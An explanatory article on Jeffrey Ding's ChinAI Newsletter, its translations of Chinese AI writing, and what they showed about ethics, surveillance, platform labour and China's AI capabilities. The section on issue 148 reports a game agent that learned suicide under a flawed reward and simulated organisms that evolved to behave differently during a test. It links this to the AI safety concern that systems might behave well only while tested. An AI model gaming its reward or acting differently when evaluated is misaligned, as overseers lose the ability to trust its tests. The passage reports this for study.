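# The ChinAI Newsletter, 2018 to 2022: Jeffrey Ding's translations of Chinese writing on AI

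## What was the ChinAI Newsletter, and how was it made?

The ChinAI Newsletter is an email newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing about artificial intelligence into English and comments on it. He started it in early 2018, as a graduate student at Oxford. By the end of 2022 he had sent more than 200 issues and had over 10,000 subscribers, and he had become an assistant professor at George Washington University. He translated material ranging from government white papers to magazine features about worn-out programmers. Almost all of it was already public in China, but few Western analysts were reading it.

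Interest in the subject was high when Ding began. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, had published the New Generation AI Development Plan, a national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, an essay from the Washington think tank New America, lists some of what followed within six months: Xi Jinping mentioned AI in his report to the Communist Party's congress in October, and in January Beijing announced a large AI park in Zhongguancun, an area already full of internet companies.

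At about the same time, a research group on AI governance was starting up at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The group, GovAI (first a Program, later a Centre), wanted interns and preferred people who knew Chinese. Ding was then taking a master's degree in international relations. Born in Shanghai, he had moved to Iowa City at the age of three and kept up his Chinese through weekend classes, then as a Chinese major at the University of Iowa. He applied, as he recalled in early 2021 on the McKinsey Global Institute podcast *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*.

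GovAI assigned Ding to write a report on China's AI development. One of his sources was a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the internet company Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Ding translated parts of it and emailed them to about ten colleagues at first. His colleagues liked the translations, so he kept sending them every week, and the emails grew into a newsletter. The report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, came out in March 2018 and also drew on his translations.

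The first issue dates from about the same month. Ding dates the tenth to May 2018 in ChinAI's *A 10,000-character treatise on China's Palantir?* (2026), which returns to that issue's subject, a data company called MiningLamp that sold to police departments. Counting back nine weekly issues puts the first in March, or at the earliest the last days of February. A passage from the Tencent book is the most likely candidate for its contents, but this is less certain because Ding did not tell his McKinsey interviewer which email he numbered first.

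### The language asymmetry

In April 2019, Ding explained the newsletter's purpose in an account of his first year, which the technology site TechNode republished. Four of its five lessons are conclusions he had drawn from the translations, about overrated Chinese capabilities, state surveillance, the international character of research and Chinese concern about ethics. The other is the premise of the newsletter, what he called a language asymmetry.

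Ding observed that Chinese readers get Western AI news almost at once. Chinese outlets translate and analyse it within a day or two, whether it is a report on malicious uses of AI, a breakthrough at DeepMind or OpenAI, or an op-ed by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. He attributed this speed to a crowded and fast-growing market in science and technology news, where sites such as Xinzhiyuan, Leiphone and Jiqizhixin competed for readers and, in his judgment, often outdid their Western counterparts in content and scale. In a version for *MIT Technology Review*, which The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) excerpted, he added a second cause, which was that most Chinese researchers can read English anyway. Very little Chinese AI news reached Western readers.

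Ding based this observation on experience and put no number on it. Michael Chui, who interviewed him for the McKinsey Global Institute, offered some independent support when he remarked that the institute's English reports appear in Chinese on the social network Weibo well before the institute can finish its official translation. The newsletter's fourteenth issue, *The Bostrom of China?*, provides an example from its first months. The whole issue was about a long essay on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang. Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend passed the essay along, but a professor of political philosophy told him, when he asked, that Zhao was very influential in China. Ding was by then the China specialist of an AI governance group, so an ordinary English-speaking analyst was presumably even less likely to come across the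 essay.

The newsletter's remedy was to translate Chinese authors at length. Its podcast listing, Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter*, describes this as a bet that the people who know most about many questions in Chinese AI are Chinese people who are already writing about it in Chinese. On this view, foreign correspondents and China scholars are useful, but a translator can find some things they miss. In issue 61, Ding also described the newsletter as a kind of knowledge arbitrage and noted that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had started translating Chinese technology media too.

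By 2021 Ding thought the gap was closing a little. He credited better reporting at Protocol, Quartz and Reuters, long appendices of translated extracts in reports from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese digital policy documents. Still, far less was translated from Chinese into English than from English into Chinese. He told Chui "there's no use for me" once that asymmetry was gone.

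### Ding's posts, and what they changed

In the mid-2018 issues, Ding described himself as a graduate student and the China lead of GovAI. By August 2019 he was a doctoral candidate in international relations, a researcher at GovAI and a research fellow at CSET.

Ding then held two fellowships at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). The first was predoctoral. In early 2021 he was doing it remotely from his parents' house in Iowa City and still had a dissertation to write. The second was a postdoctoral fellowship sponsored by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. He used that title in issue 173, *Language Understanding and Generation Evaluation (LUGE) by Baidu*, in the spring of 2022 or shortly before. A Georgetown University event notice from that period, *Chinese Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Tech and Trade*, describes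 him as a CISAC postdoc who was still a research affiliate of GovAI and would join George Washington University as a professor in the fall of 2022.

These moves had little effect on the newsletter. Ding did change how he described it, but early on, while he was still at Oxford. In 2018 he offered "weekly translations of writings on AI policy and strategy from Chinese thinkers". By August 2019 he was calling the translations "(sometimes) weekly" and their subject "Chinese-language musings on AI and related topics", and he was still using both phrases in 2022. He averaged about four issues every five weeks from the tenth issue to issue 203, which came out on 14 November 2022. CSET (2022) recorded that date because Ding had recommended one of its reports, *A Critique of Health Codes as the Digital Leviathan*, in the issue.

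The shift from "policy and strategy" to the broader "musings" reflects a change in Ding's interests. He told Chui that he had started out covering great-power competition but had grown more interested in how people live with AI systems. One of his favourite recent translations was about delivery drivers and the algorithms that press them to go faster.

### Inside one issue

Issue 184, *Year 4 of ChinAI (10k readers)*, went out around mid-2022 and is a good example of the newsletter's mature format. It opens with a note on the newsletter's fourth anniversary, a request for paid subscriptions and a link to the archive of past issues. The feature translation, which is the week's main Chinese text, follows. In this issue, it is an article on why programmers at big Chinese internet companies dread turning 35.

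A short passage headed "Context" comes first. In it, Ding explains that the article was prompted by a viral video in which Yang Xi, a 38-year-old programmer, talked about negotiating his resignation. The article was published by Caijing ELaw, a WeChat account that covers internet governance and belongs to *Caijing*, a business magazine known for critical investigations. Ding adds that the account is becoming one of his favourites. This may be the most useful part of the email for readers who don't know the Chinese press, since it gives them some idea of how far to trust what follows.

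Most of the issue is taken up by the "Key Takeaways", a bullet-point digest of the article with translated quotations. Colleagues joke that a programmer nearing 40 should report for duty as a driver at the ride-hailing company Didi. A former head of global recruitment at Huawei explains how few promotions lead from the middle ranks to the top. Xia Bingqing, an associate professor at East China Normal University, found in her fieldwork that work at the large companies has become standardised and repetitive, like work on an assembly line. The Chinese term for a big tech company, *dachang*, also means "big factory". According to the careers platform Maimai, more than 40 percent of employees over 35 who leave large tech companies go to small and medium-sized firms, and 38.2 percent start their own.

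A link to the full English translation, in a separate document, follows the digest. The next section, "Four to Forward", is a short list of recommended links. Ding normally fills it with other people's work and labels some items "must-read" or "should-read". For the anniversary he chose four of his own issues from the past year, including a collection of Chinese jokes about AI failures and a white paper on computing power.

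The digest's bullet points mix Ding's summary, the article's claims and Ding's own comments, and a reader of the email alone cannot always tell them apart. The remark about "big factory", for instance, could be Xia's, the reporter's or Ding's. Readers can settle such questions by opening the full translation.

In other issues, he put his opinions in a separate section. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), issue 73, starts with takeaways from a contributor who attended the conference, followed by "Jeff's thoughts", which are much more critical. The head of the academy's research institute had told the audience that the institute had released the world's largest dataset for object detection. Ding found that the scientific paper behind the dataset came from Megvii, a facial recognition company, and listed the academy as one of three funders. He suspected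 that the academy's contribution to such work was mostly public relations.

The earliest issues were plainer. The eleventh, *Companies involved in expanding China's public security apparatus in Xinjiang*, covered two companies in a few bullet points each and included some ungraded links. Ding also invited readers to comment on the translations and told them to check their spam folders.

### Finding the texts

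Ding estimated in October 2019 that about half of what he translated came from the new technology media. He was speaking to the writer Johanna Costigan for *Four Specialists Describe Their Diverse Approaches to China's AI Development* (2020), and said that about ten such platforms, which published mainly through WeChat, treated AI as a main subject. Leiphone and Jiqizhixin belong to this group. Huxiu, a technology news and opinion site, belongs to it more loosely, and was the source of the article behind ChinAI issue 172, *Debunking AI Salary Myths*.

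The other half was a mixture of white papers from CAICT and other official bodies, rankings by the consulting firm Yiou, essays by individuals, and surveys by the Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Center, which audits the privacy policies of apps and websites. Ding highly valued an essay by Li Guofei, a well-known figure among Chinese investors, who had interviewed Tencent insiders about the state of the company's algorithms.

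Ding learned of some texts from other people. The best-documented case is issue 61, on social credit blacklists, the official lists that restrict people the authorities consider untrustworthy. In *A Backlash to Social Credit Blacklists?*, Ding credits the American Mandarin Society's newsletter with the tip for the main article, a newspaper commentary about a teacher who was blacklisted for beating pupils with textbooks. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School's China Center then pointed him to a second article, which explained how the lists work, and Ding published both.

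In later years readers helped choose what Ding translated. In an "Around the Horn" issue, he previews ten recent Chinese articles, each with a line about its source, and readers vote by email or comment on which he should translate next, as ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)* (2025) explains. The practice almost certainly began before the end of 2022, although the evidence is indirect. Ding's *Around the Horn (13th edition)* (2023) was issue 245, dated 27 November 2023, only 42 issues after the one of 14 November 2022. To fit thirteen editions into that period, he would have had to run one every three or four issues, but in the spring of 2026 he ran the 24th and 25th eight issues apart. Counting back from issue 245 at that rate puts the first edition in the second half of 2021.

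### Contributors, editors and money

At first Ding did nearly everything himself, translating up to 10,000 words a week. He had severe neck pain through much of 2018, which forced him to stop working this way. In issue 73, late in 2019, he told readers that the pain had made him realize he could not keep up the pace and needed a community of contributors.

By then he had already started to build one. Ryan Soh, a stock market analyst who had studied Chinese at Tsinghua University, translated the blacklist articles with him in August 2019. For the same issue, Ding asked two specialists to take what he called an "editing role": Daum and Shazeda Ahmed, a doctoral candidate at Berkeley who worked on social credit. Ahmed corrected terms of art in the translation and checked Ding's analysis. This made the issue more reliable on a subject that English-language coverage often got wrong, and Ding wanted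 someone in that role for every issue. It is unclear whether he managed this, since in issue 184 he thanks contributors as a group and names no editor. In autumn 2019 he also tried a podcast, and his guest on the second episode was Eric Drexler, a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute.

Voluntary payments from readers funded the contributors' pay. Ding compared this to how *The Guardian* and Wikipedia raise funds. Everyone gets the same content, and those who can afford to pay support access for the rest. He said in the McKinsey interview that this began in 2020, but he was already asking for such subscriptions in the August 2019 issue. Paying subscribers did get a few small privileges. In late 2019 they received a library document that sorted the translations by topic, and in the later "Around the Horn" issues their votes counted slightly more.

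The readership grew from the first ten or so friends to about 8,500 in early 2021 and passed 10,000 around mid-2022. An undated biography on George Washington University's *Jeffrey Ding* page gives a figure of more than 12,000. Paying readers were always a small minority, with just over 100 in late 2019 and just over 180, or less than 2 percent of subscribers, in mid-2022.

### The limits of the method

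Although others helped, Ding chose what to translate. Even when readers vote, they vote on ten articles he has picked. A translated article shows that somebody in China made an argument in public, but not how many people agree. In the blacklist issue, for example, both translated articles reported wide public unease about the teacher's punishment. Under "Notes Added Later" at the foot of the issue, Ding later summarised a survey of 2,209 people across China by the political scientist Genia Kostka. About 80 percent of them approved of social credit systems and about 1 percent disapproved. The two findings are compatible, since people can approve of a system and still object to one use of it, but a subscriber who read only the original email would have got a one-sided impression of public opinion.

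The other large constraint is censorship. A translator of published texts sees only what Chinese editors and censors have let through, which on the most sensitive subjects can be one side of the story. Issue 11 covered Xinjiang, where the state has built a vast system to surveil Uyghurs and other minorities. Its Chinese material on the region consisted of accounts of a security trade fair, where companies offered to help with "long-term peace and stability". Ding had to link to the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group abroad, for the view that the region had become a testing ground for a security state. He also warned that it is hard to tell what really happens at such fairs. Still, the public record is richer than an outsider might expect. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch, whom Costigan interviewed alongside Ding, investigated Chinese surveillance largely by reading what police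 forces, technology companies and government offices had put online.

In the anniversary note of issue 184, just after announcing that he had passed 10,000 subscribers, Ding said he wanted more diverse perspectives on Chinese AI. He also worried that newsletters dominated by a single voice, often a man's, could do harm if they grew too big. He had no answer yet and hoped to have a better one by the fifth year. Two years later, he opened issue 258, *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, by asking more readers to pay. In the same issue, he likened his translations to the soup noodles at a hole-in-the-wall shop and asked readers to keep reminding him not to get too big.

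## What did ChinAI report about ethics, privacy and regulation in China?

Ding disputed two beliefs that many Western observers held when he started the newsletter: that China had no real debate about the ethics of AI, and that Chinese people did not care about privacy. The podcast notes in 80,000 Hours' *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream* list "little to no discussion" of AI ethics and safety among the common beliefs he disputed in his 2018 report. In issue 14, he called this belief a "fiction". In his account of the newsletter's first year, he wrote that it was "absolutely dehumanizing" to say that Chinese people don't care about privacy, although he thought it reasonable to ask whether they value it less or understand it differently.

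One serious Chinese essay on AI ethics is enough to refute the belief that China has no debate on the subject. The belief that Chinese people don't care about privacy is harder to test because it concerns the attitudes of more than a billion people, and Ding's early evidence on it was mixed. He pointed out that Tencent had accused Huawei of infringing users' privacy with its Honor Magic phone and had asked the industry ministry to intervene. That is weak evidence of concern about privacy, since companies also fight over user data because it is valuable to them. His other example was better. The Nandu research centre had checked the privacy policies of 1,550 websites and apps, which it probably wouldn't have done if nobody was interested.

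### Superintelligence, strong AI and a wolf

Zhao Tingyang's essay, the subject of issue 14, covers both near and distant dangers. Ding lists four of its near-term worries. One is a paradox about self-driving cars, which Zhao separates from the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five). Zhao also expects unemployment, and argues that Marx failed to foresee high technology. He fears that people will become alienated from one another and that armies will use AI weapons.

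Zhao regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival and sets three minimum conditions for making it safe. The first is practically unlimited energy, for example from very efficient solar power, so that humans and machines don't compete for resources. The second is a kind of self-destruct bomb inside the AI system, which would go off if the system tried to modify its own programming. The third is a new world order based on *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", an old Chinese idea that he has developed into a theory of global politics.

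The bomb looks like the weakest of Zhao's conditions, since a superintelligence might well disable it first. But Ding's purpose did not depend on whether the conditions would work. Zhao was taking seriously the same danger as Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Ding's institute at Oxford and whose name Ding used in the issue's title.

Zhou Zhihua, who leads a laboratory at Nanjing University, argued in a piece for the China Computer Federation that researchers should stay away from strong AI (roughly, machines with at least human-level intelligence) even if it is possible. This goes further than Zhao, who asks how people could live safely with such machines. Zhou's view also carries a different kind of weight because he works on AI himself.

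In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, published the Beijing AI Principles with Peking University, Tsinghua University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. An industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent also took part. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) dates the release to 25 May. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) gives 28 May, which must be too late because Xinhua's report was already out on 27 May.

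The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* sets out very general principles for research, use, governance and long-term planning. The first, headed "Do Good", is that AI should promote the progress of society and human civilization. It would be hard to prove that any company had broken this principle. TechNode found the principles bland on the surface but thought they moved the global discussion forward. The document shows that leading Chinese institutions wanted to be seen discussing ethics, but not that they changed what they built. Ding was wary of the academy's publicity, as his doubts about its dataset in issue 73 show.

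Issue 148, *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, covered a more concrete safety problem in the summer of 2021. Ding translated a Xinzhiyuan article about researchers who had trained an AI program to steer a wolf in a simple game. The wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 1 point for running into a rock and 0.1 points for every second it took to catch a sheep. After 20,000 training iterations, the researchers found that the wolf was getting worse at hunting and had learned to run into a rock and die.

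This is because a wolf loses about 1 point if it hits a rock at once, but 2 points if it spends 20 seconds chasing a sheep and fails. A 20-second chase therefore scores better on average only if it succeeds more than one time in ten, and a wolf early in its training rarely catches anything.

Ding called the system misspecified, which usually means that its scoring rules failed to capture what the designers wanted. Some Chinese commenters also blamed the scoring. But one of the designers, who goes by Sdust, said the main problem was too little training, and with more iterations the wolf did learn to catch sheep. If the designers kept the same scoring for the longer training, then it did eventually favour hunting, but it made suicide much easier for the wolf to learn first.

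The story went viral because people on Weibo saw themselves in the wolf. One of them compared wolves to temporary workers and sheep to the promotions and bonuses those workers never get, and said the rock was for people who choose *tangping*, or "lying flat", and stop working overtime.

Readers had asked Ding whether Chinese people talk about technical AI safety, and he wrote that they did and that the discussion had gone viral. This slightly overstates the case, because the posts he quotes are mostly about burnout. A thread he mentions on the question-and-answer site Zhihu is better evidence. It collects 28 cases of AI systems behaving unpredictably.

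In one case from the thread, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the organism's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs, and the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test. AI safety researchers worry that more capable systems might also behave well only while being tested. Ding had found the Chinese thread through an English blog post on this worry by Luke Muehlhauser.

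### Xinjiang and the blacklisted teacher

The companies in issue 11 were selling surveillance technology, and the Chinese texts about them contained no ethical debate. At the security expo in Urumqi in August 2017, the regional police held a forum on using AI and video data in their work. Ding reported that Megvii became an official technical support unit of a police video laboratory in Xinjiang. Bitmain, which dominated the bitcoin mining industry, had recently released an AI chip to rival Google's, and its product strategy director praised Xinjiang's position at the heart of the Silk Road Economic Belt, China's plan for trade routes across Asia. One of the translated articles also presented the expo as a place to sell the technology to Central Asian countries.

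In his account of the first year, Ding added SenseTime to the list of companies involved in Xinjiang. He also asked for precision about what the systems could do. Facial recognition made mistakes, cameras cost money and computing power was limited, so the police could not follow everybody continuously in real time. This usefully corrects some Western reporting, though a state can oppress people without tracking everyone constantly.

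Issue 61, on the teacher whom officials had blacklisted for beating pupils, contained much more open criticism. A commentator in the *Qianjiang Evening News* asked what kind of mess would follow if people lost their creditworthiness for every administrative or legal offence. Ding expected this openness to surprise his readers. He blamed that surprise on what he called a "techno-orientalist" lens, through which Westerners project their own hopes and fears about technology onto China.

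Chinese readers were also confused about social credit. The same Chinese term can refer to the national and provincial social credit systems, the central bank's records of people's borrowing, or the courts' blacklists. Shazeda Ahmed told Ding that Chinese legal scholars generally saw social credit as a tool of administrative law, but the newspaper's commentator thought social credit and administrative law would conflict.

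Neither article mentioned an algorithm that scores each citizen, and Ding called the articles "notably tech-free". Two articles about blacklists can't show how much the whole system relies on AI. But Ahmed, who had studied the system, had seen only a few vague references to AI and big data in policy documents, and limited, fragmented applications.

The 80 percent approval in Genia Kostka's survey, which Ding later appended to the issue, does not clearly show that the critics were a tiny minority. More than 80 percent of the respondents used a commercial credit system, while only 7 percent said they took part in a local government one, so many were probably thinking of a company's credit score and not of an official blacklist. One interviewee told Kostka that there was no point in worrying because the Party already had everyone's data, from school registration forms among other things. People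 who have given up worrying for this reason may well say in a survey that they approve.

### Disputes over facial recognition

Late in 2019 Ding translated one of the newsletter's sharpest criticisms of state surveillance. Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University, had posted it on WeChat on 31 October, after Beijing announced plans to use facial recognition to move passengers through its subway more efficiently. According to the summary in The China Project's *Backlash against facial recognition in Beijing* (2019), she doubted that the authorities could protect the data and complained that they had neither consulted the public nor explained how the screening would work. She wrote that it was "time to say enough on security issues".

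Lao did not accept that companies' use of personal data was separate from the state's. In a passage quoted by the Indian think tank CCAS, she wrote that any data held by companies or other institutions is also in the hands of the government. Boing Boing's *Chinese law professor's social media denunciation of facial recognition* (2019) remarked on how strongly she expected the state to respect the rule of law and act proportionately. She may have believed this, or she may have thought it the safest way to criticise the plan. She was not a typical passenger, as she had also signed a letter supporting Xu Zhangrun, a Tsinghua colleague whom the university had suspended for criticising the Communist Party.

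Another law professor, Guo Bing, took a safari park in Hangzhou to court over its compulsory face scans. In April 2021 the appeal court ordered the park to delete his fingerprints as well as his facial data, but did not make it change its policy. Sixth Tone reported that Guo called a verdict limited to deletion "basically a waste of paper".

Guo's appeal revived public interest in the subject, and *The Beijing News* published a long investigation in January 2021. Ding's translation, Wang (2021), is titled *The Beijing Times Special Report on the Abuses of Facial Recognition Technology*, which gets the newspaper's name slightly wrong. The newspaper's think tank tested 78 popular apps, of which 67 supported facial recognition. Thirty-one of these had no clear agreement on its use, and another 31 had one but did not ask users to accept it. Only five asked for separate consent. Fifty-six did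 not explain how users could delete their information.

The offline examples involved face recognition. House hunters in Jinan wore helmets to viewings because sales offices were using cameras to recognise customers and charge them different prices. In Nanning, homeowners suspected fraud after their properties changed hands through a city app that relied on face scans. Staff at one Beijing housing estate said their new face-scanning gates had raised equipment costs without reducing the number of guards.

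At the end of 2019, Caixin Global's *Opposition to Facial Recognition Technology Grows* (2019) reported that no Chinese law specifically regulated facial recognition systems. China later introduced dedicated rules, which CSET has translated. They exempt the processing of faces for research and for training algorithms.

### Could the translations show what the public thought?

Lao, Guo and the newspaper commentator gave reasons that a questionnaire would probably miss. A survey can show that people are worried about leaks, but it is much less likely to include a question about whether the government can see whatever companies collect. Readers still need surveys to learn how many people agreed with the critics.

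The Nandu centre surveyed 6,152 people about facial recognition in October and November 2019. According to Sixth Tone's *User Concerns Over Facial Recognition High, China Survey Says*, 80 percent worried about leaks of their personal information, more than 73 percent wanted an alternative to giving up their facial data, and 83 percent wanted a way to see or delete it. Yet between 60 and 70 percent agreed that the technology was convenient and made them safer.

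*The Beijing News* had collected 1,515 anonymous questionnaires by the end of 2020, and the answers were more critical. In the results Ding chose to translate, 75 percent said they were worried about facial recognition, and 87 percent opposed it in shops and other places where people spend money. 55.5 percent would definitely avoid facial recognition if another method was available. However, about 81 percent of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, a far higher share than in the Chinese population. People who object to facial recognition may also have been more willing to fill in a questionnaire about its abuse.

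In Kostka's survey, however, strong supporters of social credit were more likely to be highly educated, well paid and living in cities.

People can be enthusiastic about AI in general and still complain about face scans. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents considered AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans. Ding was right that many Chinese people care about privacy, and the surveys are better evidence for this than the essays he translated, but they don't support the stronger claim that most Chinese people rejected surveillance or distrusted AI.

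### Platforms, riders and programmers

Late in 2020, after years of fairly light regulation, the Chinese government began a campaign against its biggest internet companies. In November it stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba. In December it opened an antitrust investigation into Alibaba, and on 10 April 2021 the competition regulator fined the company a record 18.23 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion. Alibaba had used its market position, data and algorithms to force merchants to sell only on its platforms, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2021). Investors were relieved and Alibaba's shares rose, which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) attributed to the deep uncertainty about how China would apply its antitrust law. Regulators acted against Didi in summer 2021, and the campaign eased during 2022.

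Many ordinary people complained instead about how the platforms' algorithms treated workers. Meituan and Ele.me controlled almost 98 percent of food delivery. Their algorithms assigned orders to riders and set delivery times, which grew shorter as the companies competed. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", an investigation based on six months of research. The original link on Weibo alone drew 3.16 million views, according to Chuang (2020), a left-wing journal that translated the investigation into English. A public outcry followed, and the riders became a symbol of labour exploitation (Carnegie Endowment, 2022).

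The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led the drafting of rules on recommendation algorithms that came into force on 1 March 2022. Companies had to tell users when an algorithm was choosing content for them and give them a convenient way to switch the recommendations off. Users could also delete the labels companies had attached to them. The rules banned companies from using algorithms to charge customers unfairly different prices, and required delivery platforms to protect riders' rights when setting pay, working hours and orders. The rules also served political control by requiring services that could influence public opinion to register their algorithms with the state, and platforms to promote "mainstream" values.

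Ding took more interest in the people affected by AI than in the law. The translation about delivery drivers that he mentioned to Michael Chui in early 2021 may well have been of the *Renwu* investigation. When the draft algorithm rules came out in August 2021, he recommended DigiChina's translation and expert commentary in his list of links, but the feature translation in that issue, number 157, was about young people trying to escape algorithms on their own. None of the four favourite issues of the year he chose in mid-2022 was about antitrust or the new rules, although the government had been remaking the industry for most of that time. ChinAI's coverage of the legal texts seems to have been thin.

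The article in issue 157, *Resistance in an Algorithmic Society*, follows members of an "Anti-Technology Dependence" group on Douban, a site where people review books and films and join discussion groups. A graduate student in Changsha founded the group in May 2021 after reading a paper on how algorithms constrain delivery workers. Within a few months it had nearly 16,000 members, a tiny fraction of China's roughly one billion internet users. Ding admitted that he had neglected Douban before this issue.

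The members' tactics were modest. Xia Xi, who tests self-driving cars in Shanghai, shared a shopping account with her partner and mother-in-law to make it harder for the platform to profile her. She also checked every app's permissions whenever her phone updated, because she feared that apps were listening to her. According to a video cited in the article, recordings of conversations have little value for advertising but are very useful for research on AI voice systems. Another member, Chen Zi, replaced personalised feeds with subscriptions she chose herself. Stan used only the web versions of social media because they were slower, which stopped him from scrolling endlessly. The off switch in the new rules might have helped Chen Zi, but it would have done little to address Xia Xi's fear that apps were listening.

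Issue 184 covered an article about workers at large internet companies. Yang Xi, the programmer whose video prompted the article, described his work as "the manual work of moving bricks". Most of his income came from investments and side jobs, including driving for Didi on his commute. Liu Meng lost her job at a large company in April 2022, at 35, and lived partly on a side business selling products for mothers and babies. Xia Bingqing attributed the repetitive work she had found in her fieldwork to the industry's growing centralisation. Regulators were trying to curb the same concentration of power, but ChinAI did not make the connection in its summary of the article. Older workers also faced prejudice outside internet companies, and the civil service turned away applicants over 35.

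## How strong did ChinAI find China's AI industry, and what did Ding say about a US–China race?

Ding thought that Western observers consistently overrated Chinese AI. In his account of the newsletter's first year, he blamed sensational journalism, interest groups that exaggerated on purpose, and ignorance of what engineers at Chinese companies were doing. He also objected to talk of an "AI arms race". Issue 73 of ChinAI recommended an essay by Yuan Yang, the *Financial Times*'s China technology correspondent, who remembered the phrase becoming prominent in early 2017. She guessed that journalists used it because "it sounded scary".

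The claim that Chinese AI was weak is separate from the claim that there was no US–China race, and most of Ding's evidence bears on the first. Weakness doesn't rule out a race, since a country can be losing one.

### The 2018 index

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, his March 2018 GovAI report, Ding tried to measure the gap between the US and China with an "AI Potential Index", which estimates a country's share of the world's AI capabilities on a scale from 0 to 100. He chose four drivers of AI development, found rough measures for each, and averaged the four results with equal weight.

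| Driver | What Ding measured (share of world total, percent) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of reprogrammable chips | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commerce | AI companies; investment from 2012 to 2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
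| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

China led only in data. Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, believed that this lead would outweigh everything else, and Ding used the index to test the idea. He calculated that data would have to matter more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for China to draw level. (On his figures the exact answer is about 5.2 times.)

Ding called the index a first cut and warned readers not to rely on the specific numbers. The hardware score deserves the most suspicion, because it measures who made chips and who funded their makers, while Chinese companies could still buy American chips. It accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. Without it, China would have scored 21 to America's 28. The index therefore probably understated what Chinese laboratories could do in 2018, although it did capture a dependence on American chips that would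 matter later. Some of the other measures were changing very fast. China's share of global funding for AI start-ups rose from 11.3 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, ahead of the American share.

In 2019 Ding testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and proposed a more systematic framework for assessing what he called the fuzzy concept of "national AI capabilities". The researcher Stefan Torges drew on this framework to compare AI research in the United States, China and Europe, and found American institutions ahead on almost every indicator. Ding recommended the comparison in issue 73, particularly because Torges examined the assumptions behind each indicator.

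### Tencent's data and Baidu's software

A few months after the report, Ding translated an essay that gave a good reason to discount China's lead in data. In it, the investor Li Guofei called in August 2018 for a complete rethink of Tencent's strategy. Tencent had far more user data than its rival Toutiao, a news app, but its algorithms still profiled its users imprecisely because each department treated its data as "private property". The department in charge of advertising algorithms for WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, could not see the WeChat team's data. Li also wrote that "pitifully few" Tencent engineers worked solely on improving algorithms.

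The essay attracted wide attention in China. One outlet's copy drew more than 34,000 views in a week, according to a passage from the newsletter that Asia Times quoted. Li was mostly comparing Tencent with other Chinese companies. He thought Tencent was losing to Alibaba, which had understood much earlier that it was a data company. His essay is strong evidence against treating a large amount of data as a capability, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies in general trailed American ones.

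"Only Baidu and Huawei are Really Doing AI", an article from Huxiu, argued that China's four technology giants (Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent) had promoted a top-heavy industry. Many companies sold applications of AI, but few made the chips or the deep learning frameworks (the software libraries programmers use to build and train models).

Figures in the South China Morning Post's *China’s reliance on US-origin platforms for deep learning raises questions* support this. Baidu's framework, PaddlePaddle, had 264 direct contributors on the code-hosting site GitHub, against more than 2,000 for Google's TensorFlow and more than 1,000 for Facebook's PyTorch. Large Chinese companies such as JD.com and Meituan used TensorFlow. Some people in the industry saw no need for China to duplicate existing frameworks, which was reasonable as long as the American ones remained free to use.

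### The national team and the state laboratories

In his 2018 report, Ding argued that China's ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments were all pursuing their own interests in AI. Tianjin, for example, announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council published its national plan. Ding was disputing Western accounts, which often treated Chinese AI as a single project run from Beijing.

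ChinAI issue 94, *Cloudwalk* (May 2020), applied the same argument to the "national team", the companies the government has picked or backed to lead parts of the industry. Cloudwalk was one of China's four big computer vision start-ups, along with Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu. It had just raised 1.8 billion yuan, much of it from state funds, at a valuation of more than 25 billion yuan. Its backers included the China Internet Investment Fund, which the finance ministry and the Party's cyberspace commission had set up.

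The translated article, by Wu Xin of Jiqizhixin, explained why Cloudwalk was closer to the state than its rivals. The company had started inside a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and was the only AI start-up of its size that officials had invited to help write national and police standards for facial recognition. It also had no foreign shareholders, which some in the industry considered safer for projects involving national security.

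Yet Jiqizhixin reported that Cloudwalk's biggest source of revenue for two years had been the business line that included its work for financial firms, rather than police surveillance. It described Cloudwalk as the largest supplier of AI to Chinese finance, with nearly half the market. Banks used its systems to check customers' identities, take payments by face scan and target their marketing. Cloudwalk was still not an ordinary private company, since its customers included three of the four largest state-owned commercial banks.

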